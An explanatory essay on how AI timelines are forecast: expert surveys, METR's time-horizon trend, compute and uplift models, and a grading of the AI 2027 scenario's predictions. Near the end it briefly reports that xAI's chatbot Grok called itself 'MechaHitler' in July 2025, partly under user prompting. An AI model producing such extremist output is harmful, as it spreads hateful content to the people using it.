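A survey of 1,000 people sounds reliable, but their errors don't cancel out if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each person's estimate is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average of 1,000 estimates will typically be wrong by about four months. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is:

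10 × √(0.3 + 0.7/1,000) ≈ 5.5 years

At that correlation, the 1,000 people provide about as much information as three independent forecasters. Adding another 1,000 would hardly help.

AI researchers read the same papers, use the same products and see each other's forecasts, so when an impressive AI system appears, many of them will probably move their predicted dates in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But all three rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between three independent sources, although the shift may still be justified.

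Language models are an extreme example of forecasters whose answers aren't independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Kauk warns that their answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts, so a match between the models' estimates and the experts' would not be independent support for either.

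### Intervals that are too narrow

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They answered with 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true answer nine times out of ten. *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) describes the results.

One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a widely recognised programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to contain the result, but readers gave ranges so narrow and varied that no possible result fell inside more than half of them.

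Carlini could therefore tell before the contest that his readers were overconfident. If half of them answer 50% to 70% and the other half 80% to 95%, at most half can be right, whatever the result. Well-calibrated readers might all miss because they shared a mistaken assumption, but some possible result would have to fall inside at least 90% of their ranges. He found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and those who thought language models would never be useful.

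Carlini's readers volunteered and many were probably not experts, so the results don't show how overconfident AI researchers are. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than a quarter of the researchers who gave a probability for AI being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 answered 100%. That answer allows no chance that a war, a long economic depression or an unexpected technical obstacle will prevent it.

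Overconfidence strengthens the case for averaging probabilities. If Ann and Cara are both overconfident, averaging their probabilities produces a wider range than either gave, but it can't correct for an assumption they both make.

### What a curve shows and what it hides

A distribution assigns a probability to unlikely dates, which a single story can't do. The 2023 forecast put the probability of HLMI at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A government official could use this distribution to decide how much to spend on preparing for the early 2030s and whether to keep funding research that would become useful in 2080. Reading AI 2027 might convince the official that an early date was possible, but they still wouldn't know whether to give it a probability of 2% or 20%.

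Probabilities also let people measure how much they disagree. Two people arguing about whether a scenario is realistic might find that one gives automated AI research a 15% chance by 2030 and the other 25%. The differences among AI researchers are much larger. When Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, a quarter of the individual forecasts gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

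The published charts can make disagreement among forecasters hard to see. AI Impacts drew a narrow band around its combined curve, but the band showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band containing 95% of individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart.

The combined curve can also represent a view that hardly anyone holds. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%. Readers could mistake an average around the middle for widespread uncertainty, when many respondents were nearly certain but disagreed.

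Readers also can't tell from a date why a forecaster chose it. One person might expect AGI in 2040 because companies need that long to build enough data centres, while another expects researchers to make a breakthrough shortly before then. If construction speeds up, the first should change their forecast, but the second has little reason to. Cybernews therefore had to ask researchers separately what AGI would require. In its poll, 52% thought it would need a fundamental discovery, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be.

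The same is true of what happens after the milestone. When Sacher and colleagues also asked people about their own jobs, more than half of Anthropic staff thought that AI could handle 80% or more of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers thought so. Yet in both groups, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

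## Extrapolating trends and modelling progress

Unlike people answering a survey, forecasters who extend a trend have to say which trend they are following, how fast it is growing and what level counts as reaching the milestone. Critics can dispute each answer. AI forecasters usually extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published measurements of this trend since March 2025. Some models of what causes AI progress also rely on METR's measurements.

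### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human working time, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster. The measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's blog post about the paper (2025) reports that human time strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

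To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the AI's chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.7, the AI completes half of 12-hour tasks, about 80% of three-hour tasks and about 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore about three hours. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the two have grown at similar rates but that the 80% horizons are much shorter.

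METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of them: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the horizon doubles at a roughly constant rate.

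The estimated rate of progress depends on the trend's starting year. After revising its tasks in January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any threshold:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

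If the threshold is a one-month task, or 167 working hours, the horizon has to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. That would take 338 days at 89 days per doubling, ending in January 2027, or 745 days at 196 days per doubling, ending in February 2028. A one-year task of 2,000 hours needs 7.4 doublings, and a ten-year task needs 10.7.

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
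|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

These dates are almost five years apart, although they all start from the same measurement. Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which take ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Nobody knows which threshold is right. AI 2027 estimated that AI would need an 80% horizon of between one month and ten years to automate AI research. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% also delays the date. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, reaching the same threshold takes two more doublings.

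The choice of doubling time depends on why progress sped up in 2024. Kokotajlo's explanation in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is that AI companies began to use far more reinforcement learning around that time, training models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They can't keep increasing it at the same pace once it takes up most of their computing power, so he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average. If he is right, a doubling time of 89 days is too short for a forecast several years ahead. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, even 89 days could be too long.

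The AI Futures Project suggests expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. In early 2026, this rule would have justified extending the fast trend for about two years and the long one for about seven. By that standard, the September 2028 date in the table relies on extending the fast trend slightly too far.

The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the fastest rate, those limits would put a one-month horizon between June 2026 and May 2027.

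### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model accurately only if its tasks include some that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the model's limits. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

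Longer tasks are expensive to create, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up measuring horizons by 2027. If that happened, forecasters could not tell steady growth from sudden acceleration when the difference mattered most.

METR published an expanded set of tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

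That result allows a rough check on the extrapolation from Opus 4.6. By September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the horizon would have reached 62 hours at the fastest rate, 37 at the middle rate and 25 at the slowest. If a working week is 40 hours, the middle rate came closest. The check can't rule out the other two, because the starting value was very uncertain and METR had changed the tasks.

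The new set also has a weakness at the long end. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR estimated its added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set. Any error in such estimates carries over into the time horizon, so estimates that are twice as high as they should be add a doubling that never happened.

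METR also tested the models on work that needs judgement, and they did much worse. METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so AI companies can train models for coding and mathematics more easily than for choosing a research direction. A forecaster who extends METR's main trend to the automation of all AI research therefore assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to judgement, or that judgement will catch up soon afterwards.

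Witkin considers the exercise close to worthless. He points out that METR's paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely limited and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons to distrust the number of hours. They are weaker reasons to distrust the growth rate, since a measure that always overstates the horizon fivefold would still show the correct doubling time. The growth rate is wrong only if that factor changes as AI improves.

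### Biological anchors

Extrapolating a trend can't show what would happen if chip production stalled, or if AI took over more of the work of improving AI. To estimate those effects, a forecaster needs a model of what drives AI progress. The earliest such models treated computing power as the main driver and used the human brain to estimate how much would be enough.

The AI Futures Project traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

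Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain, rather than to run one. She also allowed for better algorithms. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and algorithms by multiplying physical computing power by the efficiency of the software, so doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. In this kind of model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford enough effective compute, and Cotra's median arrival date was 2050.

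Suppose a comparison with the brain suggests that transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, transformative AI would arrive in six years. Because growth is exponential, an error of a factor of a thousand in the estimated requirement would move the date by only three years, so even a very rough estimate can be useful. However, the forecaster also has to know that growth will continue and that enough compute will produce transformative AI.

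Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added a feedback loop. It divides AI research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, software improves faster, which helps AI take over still more. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project says updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034.

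It's too early to give this family of forecasts much credit, though the AI Futures Project thinks its record is surprisingly good. Moravec's first date passed long ago without human-level AI, and the dates Kurzweil and Legg chose haven't arrived yet.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a model that uses METR's measurements as its reference point instead of the brain. It estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach a given time horizon, then projects progress from there in three stages.

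The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that an AC would need and extends METR's trend until it reaches that length. The horizon grows with effective compute rather than with time, so a shortage of chips, money or researchers slows its growth, while automation speeds it up. AI that writes code faster lets researchers run more experiments, which improve the software and so raise effective compute. Each further gain in coding speed helps less, because the experiments also need computing power and the company's supply is limited.

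In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which makes human researchers unnecessary. The stage's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves.

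The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence. Its speed depends partly on whether each doubling of AI R&D uplift takes less time than the one before. Uplift is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Let b be the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, and suppose the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.7, ten doublings take 19 months, and even an infinite number would take 20. If b is 1.2, ten doublings take 13 years.

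The model behind AI 2027 assumed that b was about 0.7. In the new model, the median b is 1.2, which means that progress would gradually slow if only research taste improved. It is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The full model produces faster progress than b alone would give, because it also includes additional computing power and better coding. Its results range from superintelligence within months to a long wait for more chips.

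The forecaster gives a range for each uncertain parameter, and a computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The resulting dates form a timeline distribution. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### Which parameters matter

The most important guess in the December 2025 model is the shape of the horizon trend. The preferred curve is superexponential, meaning each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. Kokotajlo reported that switching to exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and a faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

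*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how two other parameters changed over the next three months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. If ten doublings remained, that change would bring AC forward by 15 months. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut the horizon he required for AC from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Together with the new data, changes like these moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

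If a forecaster can change the time horizon required for Automated Coder (AC) after seeing one impressive model, that threshold isn't very firm. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this a huge weakness of time horizons and said it wasn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to AC. They added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute AC needs.

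The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates.

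| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The finish line now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds less than four months. The difficulty is knowing what uplift is today. An earlier METR study of software developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026.

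The growth rate is uncertain for the same reason. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but some of that increase could arise because the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate their own speedup, but argue that the trend would still hold if the bias stayed constant.

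Better experiments are starting to appear. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Random assignment removes the problem of self-reporting, but this was a pilot on a single task, and it compared only two AI models. Forecasters also need a comparison with no AI, because the growth in uplift depends on its starting level. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2, Fable 5 would raise it to about 2.2, and uplift minus 1 would have doubled two and a half times. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 2, uplift minus 1 would have doubled only 1.4 times.

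The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues related revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow, so they assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They then had to guess how much a company would earn when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to count, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers, even if its AI is no closer to replacing programmers.

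The three methods gave similar dates for AC, and Kokotajlo treated this as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the methods share one model of computing power and research. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. They admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

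Lifland and Halstead then adjusted the model's output using their own judgement. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland and colleagues' final forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

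| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the same model and saw the same evidence have median forecasts more than two years apart, and their 90th percentiles differ by 40 years.

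### Errors in the AI 2027 model

Critics of the timelines model behind AI 2027 objected especially to its superexponential curve. If the next doubling of the horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 5 / 0.1, or 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whatever it is today.

Choosing this curve largely determines the forecast, because AI's current time horizon then has surprisingly little effect on the date. Such a curve reaches a one-year horizon in 27 months from a starting point of 12 hours, and in 38 months from 12 minutes. A starting horizon 60 times shorter therefore delays the date by only 11 months, compared with 30 months under exponential growth with the same five-month doubling time.

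The AI Futures Project replies that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon would be infinite. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must eventually bend upward, but it doesn't show when. Kokotajlo accepts that the change could also come as a sudden jump, and the new model lets users choose an exponential or even slower curve.

The team found other problems when it rebuilt the model. With median parameter values and the superexponential curve, the old version had predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than AC, in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had unintentionally assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and it had a bug in how it estimated uplift between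 the present and full automation. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments, and the rest from revised parameters and slower projected growth in resources.

The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. So the earlier forecast was off by years for reasons that nobody could have discovered by watching AI progress. Publishing the model let people find such errors, which they couldn't have done with an unexplained hunch.

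### How much the mathematics adds

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight asks whether a formal model improves on thinking hard and making up some numbers. A model also contains made-up numbers, but the mathematics makes them harder to see. Dynomight thinks simulation works best when the rules are well understood but their combined effects are too complicated to work out mentally, as with the climate. The main AI 2027 timelines model met neither condition, because it mostly projected a single line on a graph.

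Dynomight instead drew 50 possible futures for METR's 80% horizon by hand and counted when they crossed three thresholds.

| Threshold | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Reached by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2028.7 | 2032.3 | 2039.3 | 94% |
| One year | 2029.5 | 2034.8 | 2041.4 | 88% |
| Ten years | 2029.2 | 2037.7 | 2045.0 | 54% |

The dates in the bottom row, like LEAP's for AGI, must assume that the milestone is reached. Otherwise, the 90th percentile couldn't be 2045 when the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is only 54%. Across all 50 curves, the chance of a ten-year horizon by late 2037 is about 27%, not 50%.

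The exercise still shows a forecaster's assumptions, and dynomight argues that it keeps attention on the main question. If someone agrees that a one-year horizon means AGI is close, faults in a particular model give them little comfort unless measured horizons also stop rising.

This criticism applies only partly to the December 2025 model, because it has separate inputs for computing power, researchers and experiments. Forecasters can use it to estimate the effect of a chip shortage, which they can't do with a hand-drawn curve. But nobody understands how those inputs combine as well as physicists understand the atmosphere. The model's most useful results may be the comparisons between settings. If changing one assumption moves the forecast date for AC by five years, that assumption is worth debating, even if neither date is very reliable.

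### Shorter horizons on real work

Ramez Naam objects to the data that all these forecasts start from. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google had released on how well AI did their own research work. At an 80% success rate, he found horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for failures caused by unclear instructions from researchers or broken tools. Estimates from METR's trend and the ECI were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

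Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, whereas an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The same work would therefore count as a shorter task inside OpenAI. But this explains at most a factor of ten of the gap.

A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by five doublings, which is 15 months at METR's fastest rate and 2.7 years at its slowest. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

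OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. It reports that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through those figures, using the middle of each range, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run one. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16.

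A curve drawn through two points is crude, and the 80% values lie well below the range of the tasks. Still, they suggest why Naam and METR can look at AI in the same year and disagree about how fast it is improving. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate from either the 50% or the 80% horizon on METR's tests, because the two rise together, but on OpenAI's work the forecast could depend on which one they choose.

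Which success rate matters depends on the milestone. A company that dismissed its programmers would need AI that rarely fails, so Naam's 80% figures are a serious warning for AC. But a researcher who can check the result and try again benefits from an agent that succeeds half the time. AI could therefore speed up research long before it can do the work alone, and Naam himself mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. That help also varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs its models for users, so a single horizon for "AI research" averages over jobs that AI may automate years apart.

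## How accurate AI scenarios have been

Daniel Kokotajlo published a five-year AI scenario in 2021, before he led the team that wrote AI 2027. Nearly all of the 2021 scenario can now be checked against what happened, but only the early part of AI 2027 can, and in that part the world still looks much like the present. The team has since moved its own forecast dates later, then earlier again.

### A scenario from 2021

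Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) covers 2022 to 2026 year by year. He wrote it forwards from the present, as his team later did with AI 2027. He says he wanted the most realistic path he could manage, meaning that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible.

The post described companies turning language models into entertaining but unreliable chatbots, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had expected that in 2025 AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, but this also happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not happened.

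The chip controls came about a year and a half sooner than he expected, and the Diplomacy result more than two years sooner. Language models can write propaganda, but people had used them for it less than he expected. This mistake about how people would use AI matters for AI 2027, because its later chapters depend on how governments and companies react to AI as well as on what AI can do.

Readers know about the post because it was accurate. Suppose that in 2021, 50 people had each written a scenario for the next five years of AI, and each had an independent 5% chance of being this accurate by luck. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. One accurate scenario is therefore weak evidence that writing scenarios is a good way to forecast.

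It's better evidence about Kokotajlo himself. If 10% of those 50 writers had real skill, and skill raised the chance of success to 40%, a writer who succeeded would have a 47% chance of being skilled. That is much higher than 10%, though luck would still be slightly more likely. These numbers are invented, and real estimates would require collecting the other forecasts people made at the time.

Kokotajlo fully expected events to diverge from his story. In *What 2026 looks like* he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce their own history from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair reply to critics who made no forecast, but it doesn't show how much he added to what well-informed people already expected. His employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted to collect more stories like his for discussions of strategy. Scoring a whole collection of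 such stories would be a much better test than praising the best-known one.

The post also covers only the years to 2026, which leaves out the period that matters most. Kokotajlo published it to get comments that would help him write 2027 onwards, and he meant to continue until the story reached something like utopia or extinction. His success so far doesn't show whether he can predict what happens once AI does most AI research. AI 2027's summary (reposted by Manuel on the Effective Altruism Forum) nevertheless lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

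### Measuring the pace of events

A scenario can describe the right events but get their speed wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) measured this with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. At 0.5x, events take twice as long as they do in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation illustrates the calculation. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI's was at that level in October, after six months. The simplest multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33 times the scenario's pace.

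The project estimated that progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace across all its quantitative predictions for 2025. It raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Results for individual predictions varied a lot.

| Item | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
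| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI R&D uplift | Rises during 2025 | Ends 2025 about where the authors had thought it began |
| Computing power | Grows quickly | Mostly on pace |

AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5, which surprised its authors more than any other result. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on the benchmark, predicting a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, when it was 81%. They predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned, whereas AI 2027's figure for OpenAI was about 10% too low.

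The low grade for uplift comes mainly from a wrong starting point. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The AI Futures Project didn't know of that result when it published AI 2027, so it assumed too much uplift at the start. The project thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, since uplift rose during the year. A scenario with the wrong starting level will still be wrong about when uplift reaches any later level, but the mistake is weaker evidence about how fast AI improves.

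Nobody outside the AI companies can grade every prediction. The team's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But companies reveal so little about training that the team couldn't rule one out.

### Choosing an average and a baseline

The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. The team made 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. It sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

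The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures, though they were less favorable to its scenario, because it didn't want computing power to count for nearly half of the result. It thinks the main uncertainty about AI timelines is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If the seven computing items had averaged 1x, the other eight would have averaged about 0.53x, which supports the project's choice.

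In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 onward to match each pace gives these dates.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Overall figure in February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
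| 75% | Mean of 15 items, and the July figure | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of 15 items | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average changes the date for automated coding by almost a year and the date for superintelligence by 17 months. All of these dates also assume a constant pace. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and when it allowed for this, its dates at the 65% pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

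The result for time horizons is also ambiguous, because the team's published curve of how it expected the 80% horizon to grow was drawn incorrectly. By early 2026, the real horizon was growing at 0.66x the pace of that curve, but at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Critics can reasonably hold the authors to the graph, since that is what readers saw. Anyone who trusts the underlying model should use the corrected curve to judge whether AI is on course for superhuman coding in 2027. The authors' newer model would have given a multiplier between those of the graph and the corrected curve.

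The choice of baseline will matter even more at the end of 2026. Under the April 2025 model, the 80% horizon is about three working weeks by then. Under the newer model, with settings chosen to follow AI 2027's dates, it is about a year, which is roughly 17 times longer, or four doublings. A horizon of two months would be well ahead of the April 2025 curve and well behind the newer one, so critics and supporters could both claim to be right about the same scenario.

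### Predictions without numbers

The AI Futures Project judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace. But it was grading its own scenario, and graders have a lot of leeway when a prediction doesn't include a number.

Some of the scenario's predictions deserve credit. It predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, few people would use them, and more specialised agents would begin to change programming and research. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside view, broadly supports this, describing disappointing results from a shopping feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart but enormous progress in coding and research agents.

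Other predictions were easy. The scenario describes a company training its AI to follow a written document of goals and rules, which its authors admit was already happening when they published it. This detail is useful background, but it shouldn't raise anyone's opinion of the forecast.

Vague wording makes a prediction harder to grade. AI 2027 said that companies would update their models frequently instead of finishing them, and its authors thought this had come true. A reader who commented on the grading gave them only a B or B minus, because he had understood "frequently" to mean that companies would retrain a model every day or week on the latest news.

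The clearest miss is the size of the leading company's lead. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leader, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. The difference affects the plot, because a company with a two-month lead has much less time to slow down and check its systems. The same commenter asked which company the authors thought was ahead, and whether there was a leader at all when companies excelled at different things.

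The scenario also predicted that AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users prompted them to. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample but don't settle whether it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. Clear resolution criteria would have required them to decide.

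One detail of AI 2027 looked less accurate in February 2026 than it did later. A commenter had expected from reading the scenario that a company would use its best system internally for months before releasing it, but thought customers were getting the best coding agents after about a month. By November, METR had found that Anthropic was using several unreleased models, the first of which had finished training in July.

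### The authors' own dates

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

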